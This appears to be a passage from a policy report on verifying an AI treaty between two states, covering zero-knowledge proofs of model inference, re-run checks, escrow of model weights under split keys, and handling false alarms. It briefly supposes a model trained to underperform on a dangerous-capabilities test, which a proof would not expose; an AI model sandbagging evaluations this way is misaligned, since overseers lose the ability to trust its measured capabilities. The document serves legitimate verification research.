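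4. **State B proves that these numbers satisfy the equations**, and State A checks the proof against the register, the question and the answer.

Most of the work in step 4 is proving that long sums are correct, since multiplying by a layer of weights means adding up many products. The usual method is sumcheck. Suppose State B has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 4, which add up to 14, but claims that they add up to 15. State A asks for a straight line whose height is the sum of the first two numbers at *t* = 0 and the sum of the last two at *t* = 1. The true line is 8 − 2*t*, with heights of 8 and 6. To support its claim, State B has to send a false line whose two heights add up to 15, such as 8 − *t*, with heights of 8 and 7.

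State A then picks a random *t* from about two billion values and asks State B to prove the height of its line there. Two different lines cross at most once, so State B will almost certainly have to defend another false claim, now about a sum half as long. After enough rounds, State B has to prove that the one remaining number agrees with the commitment. A layer with 100 million weights needs only about 27 rounds. Real systems use curves as well as lines and add random numbers to hide the intermediate values.

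State A does not have to be present to choose *t*. State B can calculate it by hashing everything it has sent so far, which prevents it from choosing a convenient value. Anyone can then check the finished proof years later.

The proof hides the weights, but the circuit usually reveals the architecture, meaning the number of layers, their sizes and how they connect. Sun and colleagues assume the architecture is public because technical reports often describe it, but State B may regard it as secret.

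This method suits State B's claim that the public gets the registered model, but it is less suited to the weapons test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to combine proofs of many answers into a certificate of a model's test score. State B could not train the model against the questions, because it would see them only after committing to the weights. But State B would still learn whatever the questions reveal about weapons, so State A could use only questions it was willing to disclose.

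### Comparing warheads without a computer

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applied zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects. The protocol is designed to let an inspector check whether an item is identical to a reference warhead without learning what either looks like inside.

*ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses radiographic film in sealed boxes. Suppose radiation passing through a real warhead leaves 300, 700 and 500 marks at three spots on a film. Beforehand, the host secretly exposes the film to the inverse image, with 700, 300 and 500 marks. After the measurement, every spot has 1,000 marks, and the inspector sees an even grey. If a fake leaves only 600 marks at the middle spot, the total there is 900 and the film shows a blemish.

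The host could try to prepare a film that suits the fake. It therefore has to supply two films, and the inspector randomly chooses which goes behind the reference and which behind the item. A cheating host would guess the arrangement correctly half the time in a single round, but would guess correctly in all ten rounds only about once in a thousand attempts.

This approach has no electronics to authenticate, so it avoids the problem that held up information barriers. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a laboratory test that used neutrons, non-electronic detectors, and metal test objects in place of warheads.

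Like the template systems, it needs a genuine warhead as the reference. A failed test also leaks information because the blemish shows where the objects differ, so an honest host that prepared a film badly could expose part of its design. State B would be safer in this respect because it can check a mathematical proof itself before sending it.

### What proofs cost in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Committing to the weights, which is done only once, took another 986 seconds. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and a verifier could check it in one to three seconds.

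Progress in 2025 was uneven. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. zkGPT produced a proof for GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, but GPT-2 is about a hundred times smaller than zkLLM's model.

Cryptographic proofs became feasible for much larger models in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, the company's promised prototype. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a second system the same month. The table also includes two systems for training, VeriLoRA and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), with the overheads that Xia and colleagues report.

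| System | What it proves | Model | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds (A100) |
| FlashProve (2026) | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | About 223 seconds (H100) |
| Sable (2026) | One request of 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds (RTX PRO 6000) |
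| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds (A100) |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A trained model's performance on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations it covers (A100) |

FlashProve takes about 1/54 as long as zkLLM per token and per parameter used. Faster chips explain part of the improvement. zkLLM also uses numbers about 256 bits long, while the newer systems use 31 or 64 bits, which chips handle far more easily. FlashProve is also faster because it proves requests in batches and does work only for the parameters each token uses.

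Proving is still much slower than running the model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 72 times the chip time of ordinary service, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. State B could not prove every answer with that much overhead, but proving one in a thousand would add only 7–9% to its computing.

Training is harder to prove, and nobody has come close to proving the full training of a leading model. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* describes an early system that took about a minute per update for a network with 10 million parameters. VeriLoRA handles models a thousand times larger, but it trains only a small add-on, and each step takes about a thousand times as long as it would without a proof. At 249 seconds a step, 10,000 steps would take 29 days.

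zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by proving how well the finished model performs on the auditor's inputs, so the number of training steps makes no difference. But the result cannot show which data State B trained on, and State B has to see the inputs.

### Proving a random sample of answers

State A can ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, and the sampling rule for re-runs still applies. Each check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

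*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

For *p* = 0.001, this is the sample of 3,000 that the states had already chosen.

At zkLLM's rate, 3,000 proofs would take 3,000 × 803 seconds, or about 669 chip-hours. FlashProve could prove 3,000 requests to Llama 4 in 125 batches, which would take less than eight hours on one chip. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters used for each token, a model that used 500 billion would need about 240 chip-hours. Even that is a trivial amount of work for a data centre with thousands of chips.

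As with re-runs, State B must commit to its answers before State A picks the sample, and a missing proof must count against State B. But an honest State B will occasionally have no proof to give. Solberg notes that Sable has to stop if a number in the computation grows beyond the permitted range. The states could send such cases to a sealed machine for an ordinary re-run.

### Gaps in the current systems

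A proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic, while models normally run on rounded decimals, so the systems prove a converted version of the model. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 disagreed with the original about the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. State B would have to serve the converted model to the public, because otherwise the proofs would concern a slightly different model from the one the public uses. Like compression, conversion might also help State B pass a weapons test.

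FlashProve hides the weights. By default, though, it proves only one token after each stretch of text, and only if the model always picks its most likely token. An optional mode checks every token in a reply, but to a looser standard. If State B cut a reply short, the proof would still be valid for the shorter reply. Requests cannot exceed 1,024 tokens.

Sable proves the whole reply, including the model's random choices and where it stops. The proof also covers the full input, which guards against hidden instructions. If State B secretly added "avoid technical detail" in front of a tester's question, the tester would reject the proof because it included text they had not seen.

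However, Sable does not hide the weights. Each proof reveals a small random part of the encoded model, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all of it. If State A received 3,000 proofs a month, it could recover State B's model in the seventh month. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to cover hidden prompts and random choices without changing how a company serves its model. Parts of the work are unfinished, including the mathematical argument that its fastest version keeps everything secret. Proving one run of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

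A bug in State A's verifier could also let it accept a false proof, and a bug in State B's prover could leak weights. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to confirm that their protocol is sound. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast verifier on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the developers do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. They did not formally verify the prover, so State B would have to review that code itself.

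### Cheaper checks that run the model again

Karvonen and colleagues' method, DiFR, runs the model again and compares the replies. The comparison is difficult because models choose tokens partly at random and small rounding differences can change the choice. In one experiment they cite, a model given the same prompt 1,000 times gave 80 different replies, even with the randomness switched off.

DiFR has the provider use a random seed that the verifier also knows, so both make the same random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match. When a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far it scored below the one the verifier would have chosen, and averages these gaps over many tokens. Rounding differences with an honest provider produce a few small gaps, whereas a different model produces more and larger ones.

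When Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, DiFR distinguished the compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different chips. A little secret retraining of State B's model might also be hard to detect if it rarely changed an answer.

DiFR requires no extra work from the provider, and the verifier can process a finished reply three to five times faster than the model can write one. But the verifier needs the weights. For State B's secret model, DiFR would have to run in an enclave or a sealed room, so it reduces the intermediary's work but doesn't remove the need for one.

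*Verde* (2025) settles disputes between parties that have each run the same computation. Suppose two machines repeat a training run of a million steps, saving a hash after each step, and finish with different results. A referee compares the hashes at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. This finds the first step where they differ in about 20 comparisons, and the referee repeats only the disputed part. The method works only if at least one machine is honest and the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Using machines run by rival states helps with the first condition, since State A has no reason to collude with State B, but both machines need the weights and the training data.

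If the weights are public, checking can take even less computation. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a server does the large multiplications, while the user's computer does the rest and checks random combinations of the server's results. A laptop could use Llama 4 this way at 7–15 tokens a second, with almost no extra work for the server. The method would work for State B's model only if State B published the weights.

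### Proof or intermediary

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Running the model again | Human or AI examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 70–95 times the chip time of each answer proved | Up to about the cost of the original answer; more for disputes over training | Staff or trials, a guarded building and inspected machines |
| Who handles the weights | Only State B | The machine that repeats the work | The examiner |
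| Who handles the test questions | State B | The machine that repeats the work | The examiner |
| Judgement | None | None, beyond setting a tolerance for rounding | Can assess code, questions and unexpected evidence |
| What both sides must still trust | The mathematics, the software and the register | At least one honest machine, and the room that contains it | People or models, and the hardware they use |

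Proofs could eventually replace the sealed room for the sampled requests, though the weapons test should stay in a sealed machine. State A would get stronger evidence than an enclave provides, without relying on a chipmaker's key, and State B's weights would never leave its own computers. This would require a system that hides the weights, as FlashProve does, covers whole replies, as Sable does, and works for larger models than either has proved.

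Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that Anthropic's suggested uses include helping regulators confirm that hardware is running finished models. This would only partly support a limit on training, because a proof, like an enclave's attestation, covers only declared work. State A would still need chip counts and network taps.

A proof also cannot make up for a poor test or an unwise limit. If State B had trained the model to underperform on the test, the proof that it scored below 20 would still be valid.

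### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had helped each of them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* names no algorithms and withholds the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and that it affects algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* reports that the research did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard.

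Whether this affects proofs about AI models depends on which problem each system relies on. zkLLM relies on the difficulty of finding discrete logarithms. In simplified form, its commitment to a weight *w* is

*c* = *g*ʷ*h*ʳ,

where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is random. Nobody is supposed to know the number *x* for which *h* = *g*ˣ. Someone who found it could choose any other weight *w*′ and solve

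*w* + *xr* = *w*′ + *xr*′

for *r*′. The old commitment would then fit a different model, and State B could prove false answers. The original weights would remain hidden, because every possible *w* fits *c* with some value of *r*. *NanoZK* (2026), another proof system, also relies on discrete logarithms and acknowledges that a quantum computer could break them.

FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions instead. One of the American standards the companies call unaffected is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, which is mildly reassuring. But FlashProve and Sable use different hash functions, which the companies' statement does not cover. Nobody outside the small group that knows the details can say whether zkLLM's kind of commitment is affected either.

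New mathematics can also weaken cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant signature standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before an AI model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

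A state with better AI models than its rival might find such a weakness first and keep it secret. If State B could forge proofs, State A would not notice, just as it would not notice if State B had extracted a chip's signing key. The two states should register each model with commitments from two unrelated hash functions, so that State B would have to break both at once to swap the model. State B should also keep the weights and the records of sampled requests, so that it can prove the same answers again with a new proof system if someone breaks the old one.

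## Holding model weights or keys in escrow for release under a treaty

Later checks need the weights and records that State B used at the time, and State B could delete them. To guard against this, the two states could place a copy in escrow, where someone else holds it and may release it only on agreed conditions. Escrow could also guarantee a partner access to a model, or allow a state's weights to be released as punishment for breaking a treaty. These aims need different designs, because examiners can check evidence without taking a copy away, while releasing weights as punishment requires giving someone a copy.

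### What the deposit is for

Evidence held in escrow would stay sealed unless a dispute arose. The examiners would then open it inside a sealed machine, repeat the disputed check and release only the verdict. Storage would be cheap, since a billion requests of 1,000 tokens each take up about 4 terabytes as plain text, and a large model's weights take up about 1 terabyte. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a record of the servers' work that would be useful here. Both states encrypt it, so neither can read it without the other. But State B could refuse to supply its key whenever the record would incriminate it. The paper mentions adding neutral key holders, who would solve this problem only if they could open the record without State B.

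Events in June 2026 showed why a partner might want guaranteed access to a model. On 2 June, Anthropic gave organisations in Europe, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can help them find flaws in their own software (Andersson Lipcsey, 2026). Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off foreign users. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended Mythos 5 and another model, Fable 5, for everyone. The order lasted only 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026). However, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access again.

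Several proposals would give partners more control over a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests sending the weights of a jointly trained model to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would encrypt the weights of a US-led project and distribute parts among its founding members, whose leaders could also shut down the project's data centres. One aim, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a rule that states must share their leading models. They note that chips could hardly enforce such a rule without a trusted third party acting like an escrow provider.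 None of these proposals sets out a full escrow agreement, with a test of the deposit and conditions for releasing it.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for punishing a treaty violation by releasing the violator's weights. The closest proposal is in *Demonstrating Restraint*, where Patell and Guest (2026) suggest how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could place money, chips or other assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. They call the idea speculative and think the US government is very unlikely to accept it today. MIRI's draft treaty would instead punish violations with sanctions, restrictions on assets and, if those fail, narrow cyber or military operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

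### Checking that the deposit is complete and current

Software companies have used escrow for decades. A customer that depends on a small supplier's program asks the supplier to deposit the source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The customer may then discover that the code is out of date or that a file needed to build the program is missing, so agents sell tests of the deposit that range from checking the list of files to rebuilding the whole program.

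*What is AI escrow*, a page by the escrow company Codekeeper, applies the same method to AI. Codekeeper asks for the models, fine-tuning data, prompts, settings and passwords, updates the deposit daily, and tests whether someone could rebuild the system from it. The company has an interest in making deposits sound necessary, but the list is sensible because weights are hard to use without the serving code and the table that converts text into tokens.

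For State B's model, the procedure could go like this:

1. **State B deposits one encrypted package.** It contains the weights, the token table, the serving code and the settings. For evidence, State B adds its records of requests. A neutral vault keeps the package, and other people keep the key.

2. **A sealed machine opens the package and hashes the weights.** The result has to match the register.

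3. **The machine runs the model.** It answers a set of ordinary questions, and its replies should match those of the public service. This would expose a missing file or a wrong setting.

4. **The key holders rehearse.** They rebuild the key inside the machine, which uses it to open the package and then erases everything. Without a rehearsal, State B could deposit perfect weights under a key that nobody else could rebuild.

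5. **State B repeats the deposit for every new version.** It may not offer a version to the public until the vault confirms receipt. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that would enforce such a rule by refusing to run a new model until its owner had shared it.

### Splitting the key among five holders

A single key holder could open the package alone, or lose the key and lock everyone out. Threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids both problems by splitting the key among *n* holders. Any *k* of them can rebuild the key, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. For example, the holders could be State A, State B, Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland, with any three able to rebuild the key.

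As a toy example, let the key be 42. State B picks two random numbers, 17 and 5, and uses them to draw a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at 42:

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x* + 5*x*².

It gives each holder one point on the curve, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. State A gets *f*(1) = 64, State B *f*(2) = 96, Brazil *f*(3) = 37, Singapore *f*(4) = 89 and Switzerland *f*(5) = 50. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out where it crosses the axis. State A, State B and Brazil, for instance, would calculate

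3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59,

and adding 101 gives 42. Two holders learn nothing at all, because for each of the 101 possible keys there is exactly one parabola through their two points. Real systems do the same with numbers large enough for a 256-bit key.

| Who acts together | Can they release? | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| State A alone, or State B alone | No | No |
| State A and State B | No | No |
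| Either state and one third country | No | No |
| State A and two third countries | Yes, even if State B objects | Yes |
| State B and two third countries | Yes, even if State A objects | Yes |
| Brazil, Singapore and Switzerland | Yes, even if both states object | Yes |

Any three of the five holders can block a release because the other two are one share short. The rehearsal should test all ten possible groups of three, since State B could have given one holder a false share.

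Both states may worry about the last row. If the deposit exists for State A's benefit, State B can add a secret random number to the key, then split the result among the three third countries so that any two can rebuild it. State B gives the random number only to State A. Release then requires State A and two of the third countries. State B should not get a similar veto, because it would use the veto in exactly the cases the deposit is meant for.

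Even experts can lose a key, as happened in the International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 online election. Three trustees had to decrypt the result together. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his key, and the association had to annul the vote, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports. Requiring all three keys had protected the election against collusion between two trustees. The heise online article *WTF* observes that collusion had seemed a much greater risk to professional cryptographers than locking themselves out. For the rerun, the association decided to require only two of the three keys and to write clearer procedures, according to the technology journalist Turner. Yung resigned, and another trustee took his place.

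Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share of the key, independently of the others. If there are three holders and all must take part, the chance of losing the key is 14%. It falls to 0.7% if any two of the three are enough, and to about 0.1% if any three of five are enough. But if State B is one of the five and refuses to cooperate in a dispute, three of the remaining four must supply their shares, and the chance of failure rises to 1.4%.

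Holders will also change over the years. They can refresh the shares without changing the key by choosing a new random parabola that passes through the origin and adding its value at each holder's point to that holder's share. A thief can't recover the key by combining a share stolen before the refresh with shares stolen afterwards. The holders must destroy their old shares, because any three old shares would still reveal the key.

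### The Clipper chip and the case against key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen when it had legal authority. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts. NIST held one and an office in the Treasury held the other. At the start of a call the chip sent a short block of data containing the key to that conversation, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators who obtained both parts of the chip's key could decrypt the block and recover the conversation's key.

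The two agencies holding the key both answered to the president, so splitting it protected against a dishonest clerk but not against an administration that wanted to misuse it. In the five-holder example, three third countries that depended on State A for their defence would offer State B similarly little protection.

In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found that users could also evade the escrow. A receiving chip accepted the block of data if its 16-bit checksum was right. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed and then make an encrypted call that the government could not decrypt. State B could exploit an equally weak test of its deposit. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

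Eleven specialists, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, set out a general case against key escrow in 1997. Governments wanted secret access to the keys of millions of users, within hours and at any time of day. The specialists argued that nobody knew how to run such a system securely, that it would give thieves and corrupt employees a new way to reach data that had been safe, and that its complexity would create more flaws.

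A deposit of State B's weights would avoid some of these problems because it would involve few keys, the owner would have agreed to it, and there would be weeks of notice before anyone opened the package. But it would still create another copy that could be stolen and more people who could be bribed.

### Conditions for release, and ways to stop it

The IAEA's fuel bank is a good model for writing the conditions. In 2019 the agency finished stocking a store in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. (*Domestic frontier AI regulation* compares its own plan for sharing weights with President Eisenhower's proposal in the 1950s for an international bank of nuclear material.) A member country can buy from the store if it meets these conditions:

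- An exceptional event has interrupted fuel supplies to its power station, and it cannot get fuel from the market or another government.
- It has an agreement that places all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection.
- The agency's latest report found that it had not diverted declared material, and the governing board is not considering any problem with its inspections.

The country pays in advance, and the head of the agency decides. Most of the conditions concern facts the agency establishes in its normal work, so it does not have to start a new investigation during a crisis. But a reactor uses up its uranium, while State A could keep a released model indefinitely.

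State A's right of access could depend on an outage of State B's service, which is just as easy to observe. Each holder would send the service test requests every day, and State A could ask for release if the service failed for 14 days in a row. This period has to be chosen carefully. If an outage had lasted as long as the American order of June 2026, a 14-day rule with immediate release would have given State A the weights four days before normal service returned. Requiring a further ten days' notice before release would have prevented this.

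In commercial escrow agreements, the agent usually tells the supplier when a customer requests release, and the supplier has a week or two to object. If it objects, the agent waits for an arbitrator or a court to decide. State B should have the same right to object, and should be able to end the process by restoring the service. But an objection should expire unless a panel upholds it by a fixed date, so that State B can't delay release forever.

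A breach of the treaty is a much harder trigger, because somebody has to judge from the evidence whether one occurred. Patell and Guest point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a partly automatic model. Any participant could report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council, and the UN's sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Iran, Russia and China denied that this was lawful. An automatic trigger is much less dangerous for sanctions than for a release of weights, because governments can lift sanctions that prove mistaken.

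Software should never make this decision alone. A monitoring program that ran once a month and wrongly reported a breach in 1% of its checks would have a 45% chance of producing at least one false report in five years. Patell and Guest also warn that an adversary might fake the signal that triggers a penalty. Software can safely count the holders' approvals and enforce the waiting period, but people have to decide whether to approve.

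### Weights that only approved chips can open

Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out. State B would face the same problem if the holders gave State A a readable copy. They could instead give State A the use of the model without the weights. Petrie and colleagues propose this as one use of the guarantee processors they want beside AI chips. Combined with the five holders, it could work as follows:

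1. Both states agree on a list of chips.
2. After a valid trigger, three holders encrypt their shares for a listed chip, just as each state would send its key to an enclave.
3. The chip rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and answers State A's questions. It refuses to export the weights, retrain the model or run it without the agreed safeguards.

State B could neither read State A's questions nor switch the model off. Aarne and Petrie describe this as sharing that the owner cannot retract, which is what a partner wants after an episode like that of June 2026. But State B could also do nothing if State A misused the model. As a compromise, the chips could require renewed permission from three of the five holders every three months, so that a majority could cut off access but State B could not do so alone.

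The weights would be only as safe as the weakest chip on the list because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief might need to compromise just one device to extract a model. The 2025 attacks on enclaves relied on physical access, which State A would have to any chip in its own buildings. Until chips have much stronger casings, the listed ones should be kept in a neutral data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a more speculative method for weapons and other mobile devices. Tiny physical irregularities in a case around the chip would serve as the chip's private key, so tampering with the case would destroy the key. Once a model was installed, the chip would blow internal fuses so that it could never accept another, which would rule out software updates. Ordinary wear might also deform the case and leave the device useless.

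### Theft, ageing and the danger of carrying out the threat

Every deposit gives thieves another target, and AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. However, an encrypted copy in a vault with no network connection should be easier to guard than the readable copies State B already has to protect on its servers, which many employees and programs can reach.

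The shares are probably the weaker point. If State A is one of the five holders, it needs only two more shares, which it could try to steal from three third countries. With a 5% chance of success against each country, it would get at least two shares in 0.7% of cases. A capable intelligence service might have a 30% chance against each, which would raise that to 22%. State A would still have to steal the encrypted package, so the vault should not be in a country that holds a share.

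A thief could also copy the package and wait for someone to break the encryption. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 make this risk harder to dismiss. It applies to the encryption of the weights but not to Shamir's method, which does not rely on an unsolved mathematical problem. The holders should therefore receive their shares by hand, and the vault should destroy each package when the audit period ends.

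Deposits also lose their value quickly. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that the best models with public weights trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months in July 2026. If State B stopped updating its deposit for half a year, State A might do as well by downloading a free model. Frequent updates would solve this but also make the vault a more attractive target. Weights kept as evidence do not lose their value this way, since an audit of the model State B served in March needs the weights from March.

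The deeper flaw in releasing weights as a punishment is that it would spread a dangerous model, which the treaty is meant to prevent. If the holders published the weights, criminals and terrorists could use them, so State B might reasonably doubt that State A would ever allow publication. If only State A received them, it would benefit from making a false accusation. Restricting the model to approved chips would make release safer, but State B would lose much less, because it would still have its own copy.

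The best argument for threatening to release a violator's weights is that the release could restore a balance of power that the violation upset. Aarne and Petrie discuss sharing leading models for a similar reason, though not as a punishment. But a state that cheats by secretly training a stronger model would not put that model in escrow, so its rival would receive only the weaker, declared one.

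Chips make more sense as collateral than model weights or keys. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that states could gradually move some of their chips to neutral data centres, in step with each other, so that leaving an agreement would cost them computing power. Patell and Guest also favour chips, because a state can keep using them remotely while another country holds them. If states put up money instead, they would have to agree on a date for returning it, and a violator could wait until then to break the agreement.

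Patell and Guest see two further problems. Powerful AI might make a country so rich that it no longer cared about losing its deposit, so they suggest increasing the deposit over time, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A state with powerful AI might also take its property back by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack, so the attacker would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time. For a lesser or disputed breach, the host could switch the chips off for a month and turn them back on if the accusation proved false.

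## Handling a failed or disputed check

A check on State B's model can fail because State B broke the rule, a machine made an error, State B accidentally described its work wrongly, or the test is bad, for example because State A's answer key contains mistakes. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling such causes apart the attribution problem. The checks will do little to deter State B if it can plausibly blame every alarm on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if State A treats every software bug as a deliberate breach. Cankaya wants the two states to agree beforehand on a procedure for deciding whether each failure came from error or malice, but he does not design one because the question is partly political.

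### Three ways a check can end early

In Cankaya's design without a shared chip, a check can stop before reaching a verdict if evidence is missing, a re-run gives a different answer, or the machines in the sealed room disagree.

If State B cannot produce data that matches a challenged hash, State A may conclude that State B broke its duty to keep the record, but it cannot be certain what the record contained. Baker and colleagues suggest defining a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and note that in nuclear non-proliferation it can also count as a sign of a more serious one. Treating a missing record this way is fair only if an honest State B would almost never lose one. If State B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing any single copy, it would fail about one in a thousand challenges with one copy of each record, and about one in a million with two copies in separate buildings.

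If a re-run gives a different answer, State A may conclude only that State B's account is wrong or that some equipment failed. The number of requests processed together is a likely place for an honest mistake, because it is the only detail needed for an exact re-run that changes from moment to moment. If changing that number from, say, 32 to 31 makes the answers match, the examiners have probably found a clerical error. State B should get one chance to correct an entry. With unlimited corrections, it could explain away answers it had altered to carry hidden information.

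Random hardware errors are unlikely to explain a failed check. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors. One found at most about one error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other found at most about 30. If a request occupied 100 chips for a minute, the higher rate would spoil only one request in 20 million. A defective chip could cause many more errors, but the mismatches would all come from the same machine.

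State A cannot conclude anything about State B's compliance from a single disagreement among the three machines, because any of them could be at fault. A pattern over several months is more informative. If all three were equally likely to fail by accident, State B's machine would be the odd one out in five consecutive disagreements only 1 time in 243.

### Ten false alarms for each real one

Suppose the two states make 10,000 checks a month, and one of them covers a real violation. The check catches a violation 95% of the time and wrongly fails 0.1% of honest records. On average, State A would get 0.95 real alarms and 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false ones, so the chance that any particular alarm is genuine is

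0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 10) ≈ 8.7%.

Counting the alarms would not reveal a single violation, because a month with no violations would often produce anywhere from 7 to 13 alarms. Larger-scale cheating would be obvious, since 100 violations among the 10,000 records would produce about 105 alarms.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, which depends on both the chance of being caught and the penalty. If State A acted on only one alarm in twelve because most were false, State B's chance of facing consequences would fall from 95% to about 8%.

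A second check of every record that failed the first improves the odds enormously, provided it does not repeat the first check's mistakes.

| | Real violations flagged per month | False alarms per month | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.95 | 10 | 8.7% |
| A second, fully independent check | 0.90 | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| A second check that repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 0.90 | 3 | 23% |

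Rerunning the same program on the same record can expose a temporary hardware fault, but it will reproduce a clerical error or a wrong answer key. In the weapons test, a model that fails by bad luck will fail again on the same questions under the same settings. If the second test uses 100 fresh questions, a model with a one-in-ten chance of failing by bad luck would fail both tests only about once in a hundred times.

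Even two independent alarms may not justify an accusation. The table assumes that State B cheats every month. If it cheated in only one month in a hundred, the second check would flag an average of 0.009 real violations and 0.01 false ones a month. A double alarm would then be slightly more likely to be false than real, and someone would have to examine the record itself.

### Split samples

Chemical weapons inspectors face the same problem when an instrument appears to detect a banned substance. The OPCW warns that a false positive can undermine the credibility of its results and have far-reaching political effects. Its inspectors therefore divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state as a reference, use two on site, and set aside five in case they need outside analysis, which at least two independent laboratories carry out. The state can use its own portion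 to contest the laboratories' findings.

OPCW (2024) requires each laboratory to have earned three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three proficiency tests. A failure can lead to temporary suspension (OPCW, 2021). The tests are demanding, with laboratories trying to identify suspected weapons compounds in six samples within 15 days (Forensic Magazine, *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*). According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, the organisation does not disclose which laboratories contribute to which activities. This should make it harder for a government to put pressure on them.

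State B's records would be easier to share among examiners than a chemical sample, because copies are exact, do not run out and can all be checked against one hash. But each extra copy could be stolen, so the second examiner should examine the record where it is held. The US Senate took a similar position when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, requiring that no sample collected on American soil leave the country for analysis.

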